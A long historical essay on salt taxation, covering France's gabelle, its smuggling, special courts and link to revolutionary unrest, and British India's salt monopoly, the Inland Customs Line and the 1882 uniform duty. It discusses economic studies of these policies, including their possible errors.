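Lormant writes that smugglers moved salt in bulk and in armed bands, and that their fights with the *gabelous*, the salt guards, emptied whole villages. He reports an estimate that fraud cut the monopoly's receipts by about a quarter. In Lorraine, which he studies, a pound of salt cost 5 sous, compared with 14 across the border in Champagne. The duchy also contained enclaves that belonged to other rulers. Smugglers knew that officers avoided entering these enclaves while their ownership was in dispute.

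The ordinance of 1680 allowed judges to brand smugglers, send them to the galleys or put them to death. But the judges of the ordinary salt courts were independent, and many shared the local elite's distrust of the tax. They often gave light sentences, and smugglers often won on appeal.

### The special courts, 1733–1742

The crown took smuggling cases away from these judges by creating special courts at Valence in 1733, Reims in 1740 and Saumur in 1742. Valence dealt mainly with tobacco, and the other two mainly with salt. The crown chose the new courts' judges, paid them well and could dismiss them.

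A trial could now be over in 24 hours, and most verdicts could not be appealed. Salt officers gained the right to arrest people in their homes. The word of two officers was enough to convict, and officers received a bonus for each conviction, which gave them a reason to lie. The courts could also try the many guards who smuggled salt themselves. Until then, these guards had risked little more than a reprimand from their employer.

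According to Davoine and colleagues, the special courts tried more than 30,000 smugglers between 1733 and 1789. The provost courts, which judged crimes of all kinds, heard about 12,500 cases in the study's comparison period. The special courts sentenced people to death or the galleys at least twice as often as ordinary courts. Forty per cent of their death sentences specified breaking on the wheel, compared with 25 per cent elsewhere. On the eve of the Revolution, a third of the convicts in the kingdom's forced-labour prisons were smugglers.

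The courts made the penalties for smuggling harsher, which seems to have deterred professionals. A 1990 thesis by Nicolas Schapira on the records of the Reims court describes large bands in the 1740s giving way to poor people who smuggled in small groups to get through unemployment and bad harvests. Heavy penalties may discourage people who could earn as much in another trade more than those with no other income. Part of the apparent change may come from how the records were produced, though, since quick trials and bonuses gave officers a reason to arrest villagers carrying a single sack.

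Louis Mandrin, the most famous smuggler of the century, dealt mostly in tobacco and cloth. In 1754 he led a series of raids into France from Savoy, which was then foreign territory, and in several towns he forced the tax farm's own agents to buy his contraband tobacco. In 1755 the farm's men crossed into Savoy in disguise and seized him, and that May the executioner at Valence broke him on the wheel. He became a folk hero, and Giommoni and colleagues call him a symbol of resistance to fiscal oppression. His popularity is better evidence that people hated the tax farm, which collected the duties on both salt and tobacco, than that they hated the price of salt in particular.

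People also resisted the salt tax without a smuggling leader like Mandrin. In 1753 employees of the tax farm caught Marie-Anne Heluin with smuggled salt at Vignacourt, near the border with Artois. About 400 people armed with pitchforks, three-quarters of them women, gathered and threw stones at the employees. The neighbouring villages then rebelled too.

### Did the courts cause more violence?

Davoine and colleagues tested whether the courts at Reims and Saumur led to more clashes like the one at Vignacourt. They used a database of social conflicts, defined as events where at least three people from different families used or threatened violence against another group or the authorities. About 1,900 of these events concern salt smuggling.

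They took the 12,762 municipalities within 50 kilometres of the border of the Grandes Gabelles, on both sides, and counted the clashes in each decade. Comparing the two sides after 1740 would prove little by itself, because much of the border followed older boundaries between jurisdictions. They therefore measured the difference at the border before and after the courts opened, and subtracted one from the other:

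effect = (high-tax side − low-tax side, after 1740) − (high-tax side − low-tax side, before 1740)

A lasting difference between the two sides, such as a different legal tradition, cancels out because it appears in both brackets. The method goes wrong if something else changed at the border around 1740, but a search of the royal edicts of the time found no such change.

The effect is 0.039 clashes per municipality per decade, compared with an average of 0.002 in the 1730s, hence the reported twenty-fold increase. Clashes rose from one a decade for every 500 municipalities to roughly one for every 25, so most villages near the border still had none.

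The multiple depends on the method, though both sets of estimates in the January 2026 version show a clear rise. The second set appears to come from a model of proportional change, although the notes do not name it. If so, its coefficient of 1.22 means that clashes multiplied by about 3.4. The very low starting point probably explains much of the difference, since dividing by 0.002 makes even a small increase look large.

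Other evidence also links the rise to the courts. For four decades before 1740, the number of clashes followed the same trend on both sides of the border. The increase was larger in places closer to a court. Clashes involving local people also rose, by 0.014 per municipality from a starting point of 0.001, while conflicts unrelated to salt smuggling did not change. The price gap was stable around 1740, so it cannot explain the sudden rise, but it widened after 1760, which may explain why clashes kept increasing.

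New courts with busy officers produce more records, so some of the new clashes may be ones that nobody would have written down in 1730. Davoine and colleagues get similar results using only the national archives, which supplied 71 per cent of the smuggling clashes. That check deals with uneven local sources, but it does not rule out the possibility that the state kept better records of smuggling after 1740.

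### What peace on the border would have cost

Clashes increased when the price gap exceeded 36 livres a minot. The cheapest salt across the border cost about 2 livres, so a price of 38 livres throughout the high-tax region would have kept every gap at or below that level. Davoine and colleagues use Necker's method to study this 38 per cent cut from the 1784 price of 62 livres. They allow for higher consumption, the cost of supplying the extra salt, and the money the crown would no longer spend on fighting smugglers.

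| | At 62 livres | At 38 livres |
|---|---|---|
| Minots sold in the high-tax region | 761,000 | 945,000 |
| Sales there (million livres) | 47.2 | 35.9 |
| Saved on preventing smuggling | – | +3.0 |
| Cost of supplying more salt | – | −0.1 |
| Revenue from the other regions | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| Total (million livres) | 60.1 | 51.7 |

They round the totals to 60 and 52 million, a loss of 13 per cent. Their figure for the cost of supplying more salt may be a slip. They say it should be about 55 per cent of Necker's figure of 1.5 million livres, or some 825,000, but they enter 83,376. With the larger cost, the loss is about 15 per cent.

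They call the 13 per cent an upper bound on the political cost of the clashes. They reason that the crown could have bought peace on the border for about 8 million livres a year and did not, so it must have thought the clashes cost it less than that.

This reasoning holds only if the crown knew what it was choosing. Ministers in 1784 had Necker's proposal to cut the price to 25 livres, but nobody had shown them that 38 might be enough. They also had to guess at the harm the clashes would do later. Davoine and colleagues concede that the monarchy may have been shortsighted. If anger over salt helped bring down the monarchy, the true cost was far above the bound of 13 per cent of salt revenue, which reflects only what ministers believed.

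The calculation also assumes that a gap of 36 livres would have made the Breton border as peaceful as borders where the gap had always been that small. Smugglers who already had customers, routes and weapons might well have continued for less profit. The bound also leaves out the losses that the clashes caused for everyone except the crown. The number of wounded agents more than doubled after the courts opened.

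A single price for the whole kingdom would have ended internal smuggling. Davoine and colleagues calculate that about 17 livres a minot everywhere would have raised the same 60 million. Marshal Vauban had proposed 18 livres in 1707. But the king could freely set the price only in the high-tax region, because the other provinces had privileges, including those of 1549 and 1639. A uniform price of 17 livres would have raised the price of salt in Brittany more than eightfold.

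### Riots along the tax border, 1750–1789

Giommoni and colleagues compare the 435 *bailliages*, or local court districts, to see whether people rioted more where they paid more tax of any kind. Between 1750 and 1789, a district in the most heavily taxed quarter had more than twice as many riots as one in the least taxed quarter, and its people paid about 9 livres a head more in tax. When the researchers separate direct, indirect and local taxes, only indirect taxes, which included the gabelle, are associated with more riots.

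They also study the salt border, because heavily taxed districts could have differed from others in many ways. They use the stretches where it ran within a kilometre of the border of the *traites*, the customs duties on goods that moved between provinces. Indirect taxes were about 60 per cent higher on one side of this line than on the other. They compare riots on the two sides, in the 4,100 to 4,400 municipalities within about 25 kilometres of the line.

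The jump in riots on the high-tax side equals 91 per cent of the average number of riots per municipality. It first appears in the 1760s, reaches about 100 per cent of the average in the 1780s and disappears after 1790. Tax riots account for all of it, with no jump in riots over food, work or politics. The jump appears only where the tax difference was above the median, and only where people bought more books by Enlightenment authors. Literacy made no difference. This suggests that ideas about equality made people less willing to accept unequal taxes.

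Both taxes changed at the same line, so the result cannot show how much of the unrest was due to the salt tax. People on the high-tax side may also have rioted more because the tax had made them poorer. Giommoni and colleagues accept this possibility and do not try to rule it out.

Their results are also hard to reconcile with the study of the courts, which found no significant change in tax revolts other than smuggling clashes. According to that study, smuggling clashes made up most tax riots. Giommoni and colleagues, who use the same database, report the same result after dropping riots whose descriptions mention the smuggling of specific goods. Because this rule relies on descriptions, it may miss many fights with salt guards, so the two studies may partly be measuring the same events. Alternatively, other kinds of tax riots may have increased after 1760 where the two borders coincided,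 without showing up in an average over the whole salt border from 1740 onwards.

### Hot summers

The tax had existed for centuries, and the total burden changed little after 1760, so something else must explain the peak in the 1780s. Giommoni and colleagues point to harvests. Wheat prices rose by more than 30 per cent after 1785, and the summer of 1788 was exceptionally hot. For each municipality near the border, they compare years after hot summers with years after normal ones to test whether heat increased riots more on the high-tax side.

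According to one study, a summer 10 per cent hotter than usual, or about 1.8 degrees, led to about 10 per cent more riots in high-tax municipalities than in their low-tax neighbours. The effect of rainfall was small and uncertain, so the evidence is for heat rather than the drought historians often write about.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. An earlier version of the paper, from April 2025, defined the season differently and put the effect at 33 per cent of the average. NBER's *Taxation and the Origins of the French Revolution* (2026), a summary of the newer version, repeats the 10 per cent figure, while Giommoni and colleagues write in a blog post that riots roughly doubled.

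The cause may be a confusion between years and decades. The estimated effect is 0.0077 riots per municipality per year, and the paper divides it by an average of 0.076. If 0.076 were a yearly average, the strip along the border would have had more than 300 riots a year, but the earlier version counts only about 200 in all of France in 1785. The 0.076 looks much more like a total for the decade, which would make the yearly average 0.0076. A hot summer would then have doubled the number of riots, as the blog post says.

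### Older borders under the tax border

Much of the tax border followed older boundaries, which could distort this comparison and the earlier one of population and incomes. Giommoni and colleagues cut the border into one-kilometre pieces and matched each with the oldest boundary it followed. They traced 26 per cent to Roman provinces, 10 per cent to medieval archdioceses and 44 per cent to the *généralités*, the royal tax districts. The remaining 20 per cent had no identifiable origin.

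They then repeated the estimate, dropping each kind of border in turn, and did the same for borders between regions with different legal systems, provincial assemblies, high courts or languages. The result held each time, so no one kind of boundary produces the jump. But every repetition still includes many border segments that follow some other old boundary.

A second check is more convincing. They found no jump in riots at jurisdictional boundaries elsewhere in France where taxes hardly changed. If court districts or provincial institutions made people riot, there should have been a jump at some of those boundaries. The two sides of the tax border were also alike in soil, altitude, literacy, wheat prices, the share of nobles and the number of salt and customs brigades. The jump at the tax border disappeared when they moved the border a few kilometres from its true position in the analysis.

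The study of the courts instead compares the same places before and after 1740, so old boundaries cannot explain its result unless their effect changed at that time. Because the two studies have different weak points, old boundaries are unlikely to account for both results.

### The grievance lists and the vote on the king

In early 1789 Louis XVI called the Estates General, an assembly of clergy, nobles and commoners (the Third Estate) that had last met in 1614, and asked his subjects to write down their complaints. About a fifth of the Third Estate's complaints were about taxes. Davoine and colleagues studied the lists from several hundred parishes and found that villagers named the salt tax more often than any other tax. The salt tax appears in 3 per cent of all grievances, and almost twice as often in the high-tax region as elsewhere.

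Complaints about salt became less prominent as the lists moved up from the villages to the district assemblies. Giommoni and colleagues find that the parish lists put abolishing the salt tax first, while the district lists gave more attention to customs duties. The townsmen who drafted the district lists cared more about trade than about the cost of household salt. The district lists alone would therefore understate how much the poor hated the gabelle.

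In districts where people paid 9 livres more tax a head, the Third Estate made more complaints about taxes, and the increase equalled 72 per cent of the average. Nobles, who were exempt from much of the burden, did not complain more in these districts. Heavily taxed commoners complained more about the cost and about unfairness between regions and classes, but not about intrusive enforcement. This is surprising if anger at the guards and courts was what lasted until 1789. However, the comparison is a weak test of that idea because it uses the total tax burden, not distance from a court or a smuggling route.

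In January 1793 almost every deputy in the Convention, the elected assembly that had replaced the monarchy, found Louis XVI guilty, and about 65 per cent voted to execute him. Deputies from districts that had paid 9 livres more tax a head were 27.9 percentage points more likely to vote for death. In the April 2025 version of the study, which compared areas by salt tax alone, the difference was 50 percentage points.

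The results on grievances and votes are correlations across districts and do not come from the border comparison. They control for such things as population, soil and the sale of Enlightenment books, but other regional differences could explain part of them. Some of the related estimates are also implausibly large, though their direction is more believable. Giommoni and colleagues estimate that in August 1789 speeches by deputies from high-tax districts were 21.6 percentage points less likely to defend the monarchy, although only 13.2 per cent of all speeches did so.

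### Abolition, a lower tax and final repeal

In September 1789 the new National Assembly cut the price of salt in the state's stores to 6 sous a pound, or 30 livres a minot. This was about half the old Paris price and below the 38 livres that might have kept the border quiet. By then the government had lost control of much of the countryside, and a lower price no longer satisfied people who expected the tax to end. The Assembly abolished the gabelle in March 1790, along with the internal customs duties.

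The deputies who argued for abolition came disproportionately from the high-tax region. Deputies from the low-tax regions did not openly oppose abolition, but they worried about what would replace the gabelle, since a new tax spread evenly over the country would cost their voters more. Some proposed that any replacement should fall on the regions in the same proportions as the old salt tax. Pierre-Victor Malouet, a moderate, told the Assembly that the gabelle was hard to replace only because people already paid too much in other taxes.

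Napoleon brought back a salt tax in 1806. Officials collected 2 *décimes* (a fifth of a franc) on each kilo at the saltworks, and merchants could then sell the salt wherever they liked. The rate was the same across the whole country, and no one was required to buy salt. Davoine and colleagues convert the rate to 8.9 old livres a minot, about half the uniform rate that would have matched the revenue of 1784.

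The change helped some regions at the expense of others. The new tax came to about 2.2 livres on 11.6 kilos of salt, the old legal minimum for an average household. A family in Anjou had paid 13.7 livres for that amount in the 1780s and now paid perhaps a third as much, including the cost of making and carrying the salt. A Breton family that had paid half a livre now paid about five times as much.

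People no longer had a reason to smuggle salt inside France, since there was no cheaper province to buy it from. The database records some 1,900 clashes over salt before the Revolution, but only 54 smuggling clashes of any kind between 1790 and 1850. Better policing or patchier records might explain some of the fall, but the salt tax had returned, so its existence alone cannot have made people fight the guards.

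In 1848 a new republican government promised to abolish the salt tax, but it needed the revenue and instead cut the rate to 10 centimes a kilo. The reduced tax lasted until France repealed it at the end of 1945.

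## Salt in British Bengal and the customs hedge across India, to 1879

In the 1780s, the English East India Company was building a salt monopoly in Bengal. The Company was a London trading corporation that had become a government through war, and in 1765 it acquired the right to collect the province's revenue. Salt soon became its second-largest source of income.

### How the Company took over the saltworks

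The Nawabs, Bengal's previous rulers, had charged a light duty on salt going inland. Hindu traders paid 5 per cent and Muslims 2.5 per cent, according to Banerjea's *A History of Indian Taxation* (1930). In 1760 the Company's employees, who also traded for themselves, claimed exemption. The Nawab Mir Kasim responded by abolishing the duties for everybody, which let local merchants compete on equal terms. In 1763 the Company's council in Calcutta resolved that this infringed its privileges and that he must tax the local merchants again.

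In 1765 Robert Clive, the governor, gave a group of senior Company officers the exclusive right to trade in salt, to supplement their salaries. The directors in London thought this disgraceful, and the group lost its salt monopoly in 1768. For the next few years Indians could make and sell salt if they paid a duty of 0.3 rupees a maund (about 37 kilos). Salt revenue fell from £118,000 in 1766–67 to £45,000 in 1772–73.

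Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, claimed all the salt for the Company and leased the works to tax farmers for five years. Revenue fell again. In 1777 he let the tax farmers sell the salt themselves, which did no better. In 1780 he replaced them with British officials called agents, each in charge of a district of the coast. The Company also banned private salt-making and private imports that year, according to *Environmental Changes, the Emergence of a Fuel Market, and the Working Conditions* (Kanda, 2010).

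At the start of each season, the agent paid the salt boilers an advance, and they agreed to deliver a set quantity to him alone. He stored the salt and sold it to wholesale merchants at a price the government fixed each year. The salt cost the Company between 0.5 and 0.875 rupees a maund, and the merchants paid 2 rupees, so the tax was 1.125 to 1.5 rupees, or 56 to 75 per cent of the wholesale price. The agents and their superior received a 10 per cent commission on the net profit. Revenue rose from about 3 million rupees in 1781 to 6.3 million in 1784.

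### Why auctions raised the price

Revenue slipped in the next two years, and in 1788 Lord Cornwallis, the governor-general, replaced the fixed price with auctions. Until then merchants could buy as much as they liked at 2 rupees. Now the Company set the quantity for the year, at first about 3 million maunds, and sold it at several auctions in Calcutta.

The change raised the price because demand was inelastic. If the elasticity is a half, a 10 per cent cut in supply raises the price by about 23 per cent and the seller's revenue by 11 per cent. The Company therefore had as much reason to prevent large harvests of salt as small ones. Kanda finds that agents had to keep output well below what their districts could make, and the agent at Hijili, the largest district, thought it could probably produce twice its quota. A few rich merchants added to the scarcity by buying heavily at the auctions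 and pushing up the resale price.

In the years before 1812 the Company made an average net profit of 11.7 million rupees a year from salt, nearly double the figure for 1784. By about 1830 the average auction price was 4.04 rupees a maund. A parliamentary committee put this at 288 per cent above cost, which implies a cost of about 1.04 rupees and a tax of 3 rupees, or 74 per cent of the wholesale price.

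Contemporaries argued over the tax throughout the Company's rule. St George Tucker, a senior official who later chaired the Company, defended it in 1824 as a light poll tax that people paid "almost insensibly". Its opponents replied that no government should monopolise a necessity. In 1836 the Company gave up the auctions, partly because illicit production was widespread, and sold salt at cost plus a fixed duty. It also charged 3.25 rupees a maund on salt that private traders imported.

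### What a family paid

Most modern estimates of the burden of the salt tax come from Roy Moxham's *The Great Hedge of India* (2001). *The Salt Shock* (Burga, Debnath and colleagues, 2025) relies on it for the history of the tax, and reports that a family of two adults and three children needed half a maund of salt a year, or about 10 grams a person a day. Banerjea quotes an official estimate from 1888 that agrees with this, at 42 pounds for a family of the same size.

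Moxham's figures for wages are more doubtful. According to Burga and colleagues, the family's salt cost more than two months' pay in 1788 and half a year's pay in 1823. Both figures imply that a labourer earned about 1 rupee a month. Kanda found that ordinary labourers in the salt district of Tamluk earned 1.75 to 2.125 rupees a month in 1818. Wages there may have been higher than in remote villages because silk factories competed for workers, but at 2 rupees a month the salt would have cost half as many months' pay.

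| Date | Price of a maund (rupees) | Family's half maund (rupees) | Months of pay, Moxham | Months of pay at recorded wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 4 (wholesale) | 2 | More than 2 | 1 |
| 1823 | 12 (worst retail price) | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 1836 | 5 (wholesale) | 2.5 | – | 1.25 |
| 1878 | 5 (retail) | 2.5 | – | 0.8 |

The last column uses the 1818 wage of about 2 rupees a month for the first three dates. For 1878 it uses 3 rupees, the wage Burga and colleagues give for farm work around 1870. The figures for 1788 and 1836 are too low because they use wholesale prices, which were lower than retail prices.

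The price of 12 rupees comes from John Crawfurd, a determined opponent of the monopoly, who said that adulterated salt sold for that much in many parts of the country. This was about three times the usual auction price of the 1820s. *Salt and the Indian Salt Tax* (Page 2008) gives Moxham's more typical figure of 5 rupees for the interior in the 1790s.

These sums also include the cost of making and carrying the salt. In about 1830, the tax of 3 rupees a maund added 1.5 rupees a year to what a family paid for salt. That was about three weeks' pay for one labourer, or 6 per cent of his yearly wages, close to the average burden in the French high-tax region.

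The Company cut the duty from 3.25 to 2.5 rupees a maund in three steps between 1844 and 1849. Consumption rose by more than 16 per cent, but net revenue fell by 9 per cent. The rise implies an elasticity of roughly 0.8, a little higher than the French estimate, although population growth and a shift from smuggled to legal salt probably account for part of the increase.

### The salt boilers

Bengal's air is too humid for the sun alone to make salt from seawater, so the *malangis*, or salt boilers, collected brine from salty ground and boiled it for hours in small clay pots. Kanda estimates that the Company employed about 60,000 of them. They worked from October or November until the rains came in June or July, and many also farmed.

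Salt work in the forests of the Ganges delta was extremely dangerous. In the 1788–89 season, 439 salt workers died in the Raymangal district. Tigers killed 309 of them, disease 115 and river reptiles 3, while 11 drowned and 1 fell out of a tree. Environmental History Now's *Extracting Empire* (2022) gives 52 deaths from disease in what appears to be the same episode, but Kanda's figures, used here, add up to her total. The men asked for protection, and agents tried traps, fences and noise, but none of these kept the tigers away.

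A parliamentary committee reported in 1783 that employers had cheated the salt boilers of their pay and passed them on "like cattle in succession to different masters". A new master would buy a worker's debts from the previous one, which kept the worker in permanent bondage. The Company issued regulations to protect the boilers in 1788, but critics still described their condition as slavery in the nineteenth century. The Company answered that the boilers were better off than neighbouring farmers. Both sides had commercial interests in the dispute, since the critics included British salt importers and the Company wanted to keep its monopoly.

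Kanda's evidence suggests that the salt boilers had some bargaining power until the late 1820s. The Company paid them 0.5 to 0.875 rupees a maund, while smugglers in Hijili offered 1.41 to 2.56, so an agent who treated his workers badly would lose salt to smugglers. From 1811 the Company bought surplus salt to keep it out of the illegal trade, and in Hijili it gave the most productive men cloth, red woollen caps and small mirrors. Some workers took their advances and disappeared into the forest, or signed up under false names in districts that paid more.

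A salt boiler who delivered 50 maunds received only 25 to 44 rupees for the season, and he had to buy pots and fuel and pay his helpers from that. Officers could also demand a share of the advance, so some boilers asked for straw and pots instead of cash.

### Fuel and Cheshire salt

Many historians blame the collapse of Bengal's salt industry on Britain, because salt makers in Cheshire and shipowners in Liverpool pressed the Company to open the market. Kanda argues that the industry was already in trouble because its fuel had become expensive. Salt boilers had traditionally gathered grass and rice straw from nearby land without paying its full value. Rivers washed some of this land away, and farmers ploughed up more of it. Calcutta's demand for straw to use as thatch and cooking fuel raised the price of what remained. In Tamluk, a *kahan* (a local measure) of straw cost about 0.6 rupees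 in the early 1800s and 2 rupees in 1818.

The Company's river steamers made the fuel shortage worse. They needed more coal than the mines could supply, so they burned wood as well. The Opium War and floods in the coalfield pushed up coal prices after 1839, and firewood and straw prices rose with them. Fuel made up about 40 per cent of a salt boiler's costs. The Company closed the Bhulua salt district in 1840 and others later, and Bengal's salt output halved during the decade. Large quantities of Cheshire salt arrived only in the 1850s.

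The dates support Kanda's account of when the decline began, but imports probably mattered more than that account suggests. Banerjea reports that imports rose every year from 1835 until 1851–52, and that officials cut production in Bengal as imports grew. Salt from any foreign source could have contributed to the decline before Cheshire salt dominated the market. Shipping salt from Britain was also cheap, because India exported bulkier goods than it imported and ships carried salt almost as ballast.

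The Company had little financial reason to save the salt boilers, since it could collect the same duty on a sack of salt at Calcutta's docks as on one from Hijili. The British Crown took over from the Company in 1858, and in 1863 the government stopped making salt in Bengal. It allowed private firms to make salt if they paid the duty, but nobody had enough capital to start. Kanda thinks the former boilers probably became farm workers and labourers, though she says their fate needs more research.

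### The Inland Customs Line

Imports by sea were easy to tax, but salt also came overland from the west, mainly from the mines of the Punjab and from Sambhar Lake in Rajputana, a region of princely states ruled by Indian princes under British supremacy. The duty was 3 rupees a maund in the upper provinces and 3.25 in lower Bengal, but only about 1.8 in Madras and Bombay by the 1870s. Some princely states did not tax salt at all. To protect its high rate, the government taxed salt as it crossed a guarded line.

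The customs line began as posts scattered along the roads. In 1823 George Saunders, the commissioner of customs at Agra, proposed a systematic chain of posts beside the Yamuna river. G. H. Smith extended and strengthened it after he took office in 1834. By 1869 it stretched 2,504 miles (about 4,000 kilometres) and had 1,727 guard posts and 12,000 men. Sir John Strachey, a senior official, put its length at 2,300 miles and called it a "monstrous system".

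Guards worked in shifts, about ten men to a mile. Each swept his stretch of bare earth with a branch so that footprints would show, and had to answer for any that crossed it.

The hedge, the best-known part of the customs line, began as a wall of cut thorn bushes. It needed about 250 tons of material a mile, and insects, fire and storms kept destroying it. Allan Octavian Hume, a commissioner who later helped found the Indian National Congress, worked to replace it with living plants, including acacia, Indian plum and prickly pear. At its best, the living hedge was 10 to 14 feet high and 6 to 12 feet thick. An essay in The Avery Review, an architecture journal, describes the hedge as 2,504 miles of living vegetation broken by a few stone walls. The commissioner's report for 1877 lists only 1,186 miles of barrier, of which 411 were in perfect green condition and 471 were dry. By then the government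 had removed the southern part of the line.

In 1877 courts convicted 6,077 people of smuggling salt. The average fine was 8 rupees, nearly three months' pay for a farm worker, and 3,252 people who could not pay their fines spent an average of six weeks in prison. A man who carried half a maund past the customs line avoided up to 1.5 rupees in duty. Leaving aside the time the journey took, he could expect to make money if guards caught him on fewer than about one trip in six.

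The customs line raised salt prices. Burga and colleagues compare prices in British districts from 1848 to 1930, using the share of each district that lay east of the line. Among districts within 100 to 300 kilometres of the line, salt cost about 40 per cent more on the high-tax side before 1879, and the difference disappeared after that year. Customs posts recorded an average of 4.8 million maunds of salt crossing the line each year between 1866 and 1875, at an effective duty of 2.6 rupees per maund. That would yield 12.5 million rupees a year, the sum the line collected in 1869–70.

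The researchers estimate that the market price rose by 50 to 95 per cent of the duty and conclude that the line was effective against smuggling. A price difference is weak evidence for this, because smugglers have no reason to sell far below the legal price. The official quantities are better evidence for their conclusion.

### Taxing salt at the source

The customs line existed because Britain taxed salt in transit instead of where people produced it. It could not tax production at Sambhar Lake while the rulers of Jaipur and Jodhpur controlled the works. In 1871 it leased the works from them. The Avery Review calls this a forcible takeover, and the princes were probably in no position to refuse. In 1878 Britain gained control of the salt in many smaller states in Rajputana through agreements with them. It already owned the Punjab mines, so officers could now charge the duty at the works.

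Britain also had to bring the provincial rates closer together, or merchants would still have smuggled salt between provinces. Banerjea dates most of this change to the financial year 1877–78.

| Region | Duty in 1877 (rupees a maund) | Duty after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Lower Bengal | 3.25 | 3.125 |
| North-Western Provinces and Oudh | 3 | 2.75 |
| Madras and Bombay | 1.81 | 2.5 |

The difference in salt duty between the North-Western Provinces and Bombay fell from about 1.2 rupees per maund to 0.25. At the new rates, a man who carried half a maund between them saved an eighth of a rupee, little more than a day's pay. The government abandoned the customs line on 1 April 1879. It no longer had to pay thousands of guards, and travellers no longer had to submit to searches. Net salt revenue rose from £5.2 million in 1868–69 to about £6.8 million in 1881–82, shortly before the government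 made the duty almost uniform.

The change benefited northern India at the expense of the south and west. The duty in Madras and Bombay rose by 38 per cent during a famine there. BRANCH, an online history of nineteenth-century Britain, estimates that between six and eleven million people died in southern and western India in 1876–78.

### Did the tax make people ill?

Moxham argued in a 2001 article, *Salt Starvation in British India*, that the salt tax damaged health. The blog post *Starving the natives* (2012) quotes his opening, in which he objects that writers on Indian famines had generally ignored salt. He chose Bengal between 1765 and 1878 because the tax was highest there, so any damage to health should be easiest to see. The Avery Review goes further in claiming that the tax worsened famines that killed millions, through salt deprivation as well as hunger. It cites Moxham for this,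 so it adds no independent evidence.

Some contemporaries also thought the poor went short of salt. Sir Charles Trevelyan, governor of Madras, wrote around 1859 that labourers could not buy enough for their families, though six years later, as finance member, he called a moderate increase in the tax "perfectly unobjectionable". Consumption rose after the duty cuts of the 1840s, which shows that people had wanted more salt than they could afford, but not that the lack of it had made them ill.

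Official consumption figures make widespread deprivation unlikely. In the mid-1820s the Company supplied Bengal and Bihar with up to 5 million maunds of salt a year, including imports. A police estimate of 1823 put their population at 35.6 million, which gives up to 14 grams a person a day. By 1835 supply had fallen to 3.8 million maunds, or 11 grams a person a day. If the police had missed a third of the people, the 1835 figure would be about 7 grams, still several times WHO's estimate of the minimum the body needs. These figures exclude smuggled salt but include salt used for fish and livestock.

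The averages do not show what the poorest families bought. But if a labourer's family had cut its purchases from 10 grams of salt a person a day to 5 in a year like 1823, it would still have had more than the minimum.

In April 1893 a member of Parliament cited an official named Skrine, who blamed the salt tax for cholera and for the poor health of Bengal's peasants. Hansard records yearly consumption of 11.5 pounds a head in Bengal, 18.5 in Madras and 36.7 in Bombay. Bengal's figure is 14 grams a day, more than the average adult eats now. Bombay's would be 46 grams, so people must have used much of that salt for things other than their own food. By 1893 the duty was the same in all three provinces, so the tax cannot by itself explain why Bengal used less.

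Moxham's case is more plausible for the sick and destitute than for the population as a whole. The body stores little spare salt, and cholera and diarrhoea drain it quickly, so a patient may urgently need more than a healthy person. Starving families also get less salt from their food and cannot afford to buy any. But they lack grain too, and hunger and infection would have killed many of their members even if salt had been free. The famine of 1876–78 is also a poor example of deaths from the Bengal tax, because it was worst in the south and west, where the duty was lower when the famine began.

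The tax could have contributed to famine deaths without causing salt deprivation. A family that paid 1.5 rupees a year in tax had three weeks' wages less to spend on food or save for a bad harvest. This harm is easier to establish than salt deprivation, though nobody can say how many deaths it caused.

Better evidence on deprivation would include records of what poor households ate in famine years and of deaths by cause in districts on either side of the customs line. If famine mortality had been higher just inside the line than just outside it, and the difference had disappeared after 1879, the case against the tax would be much stronger. This comparison would need reliable district death records from before 1879.

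### Blood pressure along the old line

Burga and colleagues compared health in 2015–16 on the two sides of the old customs line, using a national survey that measured blood pressure. They studied about 24,400 people in 811 villages and town wards within 40 kilometres of the line, and compared people in the same district to allow for differences in local government and services.

People on the western side, where salt used to be cheaper, were 0.7 percentage points more likely to report diagnosed heart disease than people in the east, where the average was 0.9 per cent. They were also 1 percentage point more likely to have either heart disease or extremely high blood pressure, which the survey defined as a reading above 160 systolic or 110 diastolic. Average blood pressure was slightly higher in the west, but the difference was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The finding is therefore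 more about a small group with severe problems than about blood pressure in general.

The researchers think high prices taught people east of the line to eat less salt and that the habit lasted for generations. Surveys from 2007–08 and 2011–12 show higher salt consumption in the western districts, but they identify only a household's district, so the researchers had to leave out the districts the line crossed. They found no similar difference in asthma, cancer or thyroid disease, and the effect disappeared when they moved the line 75 or 150 kilometres in the analysis.

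The health difference was about the same for lifelong residents and for people who had moved to a place, which fits poorly with the explanation from habit. Newcomers may have adopted local cooking, but something else about the place could also be responsible. The line followed the Sutlej and Yamuna rivers for long stretches, and the saltiness of well water may differ between the two sides. The researchers controlled for rainfall, elevation, dryness and distance to surface water, but not for the saltiness of well water.

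Even if the habit explanation is right, the study cannot show whether the tax harmed people in the nineteenth century. Most people surveyed were women under fifty, living when salt was cheap and most Indians ate more of it than they needed. Eating less salt can protect them from heart disease, but a hungry labourer with cholera in 1850 might have needed more. The researchers describe the effect as an unintended improvement in welfare, but their estimate leaves out the wages families lost to the tax and any deaths it caused.

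## The uniform salt duty and the Salt March of 1930

After the government of India gave up the customs line in 1879, it taxed salt at the works and the ports, and merchants could carry it anywhere in the country. In 1882 the finance member, Major Evelyn Baring, set a single rate of 2 rupees a maund (37 kilos) for nearly all of British India. Burma and the districts beyond the Indus kept much lower rates. Guards on a line of about 320 miles along the Indus still kept cheap frontier salt out of the rest of the Punjab. In 1896 the government raised the duty on that salt so it could close the Indus line.

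### A tax held in reserve

The Salt Act of 1882 let the Viceroy, who headed the British government in India, and his council set the duty by executive order at up to 3 rupees. Making salt without permission was a crime. In Madras, a law of the same year set a maximum penalty of three months in prison or a 500-rupee fine. Hansard records 188 detected offences in 1881, and officers in one district seized two tons of smuggled salt in two days.

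The system combined a salt duty with control over production. By the 1920s the government made or bought about a third of India's salt, licensed producers made another third and paid duty on it, and the rest came from abroad. Merchants who had paid the duty could sell salt freely, but villagers could not legally boil seawater to make salt, even for their own cooking.

Baring argued, according to Banerjea, that his cut made a necessity cheaper for the poor and left the government room to raise the duty again in an emergency. His successors repeated the second argument for decades.

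| Year | Duty per maund (rupees) | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1882 | 2 | Baring's cut, from 2.5 in most provinces and 2.875 in Bengal |
| 1888 | 2.5 | Weak finances; executive order |
| 1903 | 2 | Healthy finances |
| 1905 | 1.5 | Further cut |
| 1907 | 1 | Further cut; Burma now paid the same rate |
| 1916 | 1.25 | First World War; executive order |
| 1923 | 2.5 | Deficit; the Viceroy overrode the Assembly |
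| 1924 | 1.25 | The Assembly cut the duty and the Viceroy accepted |
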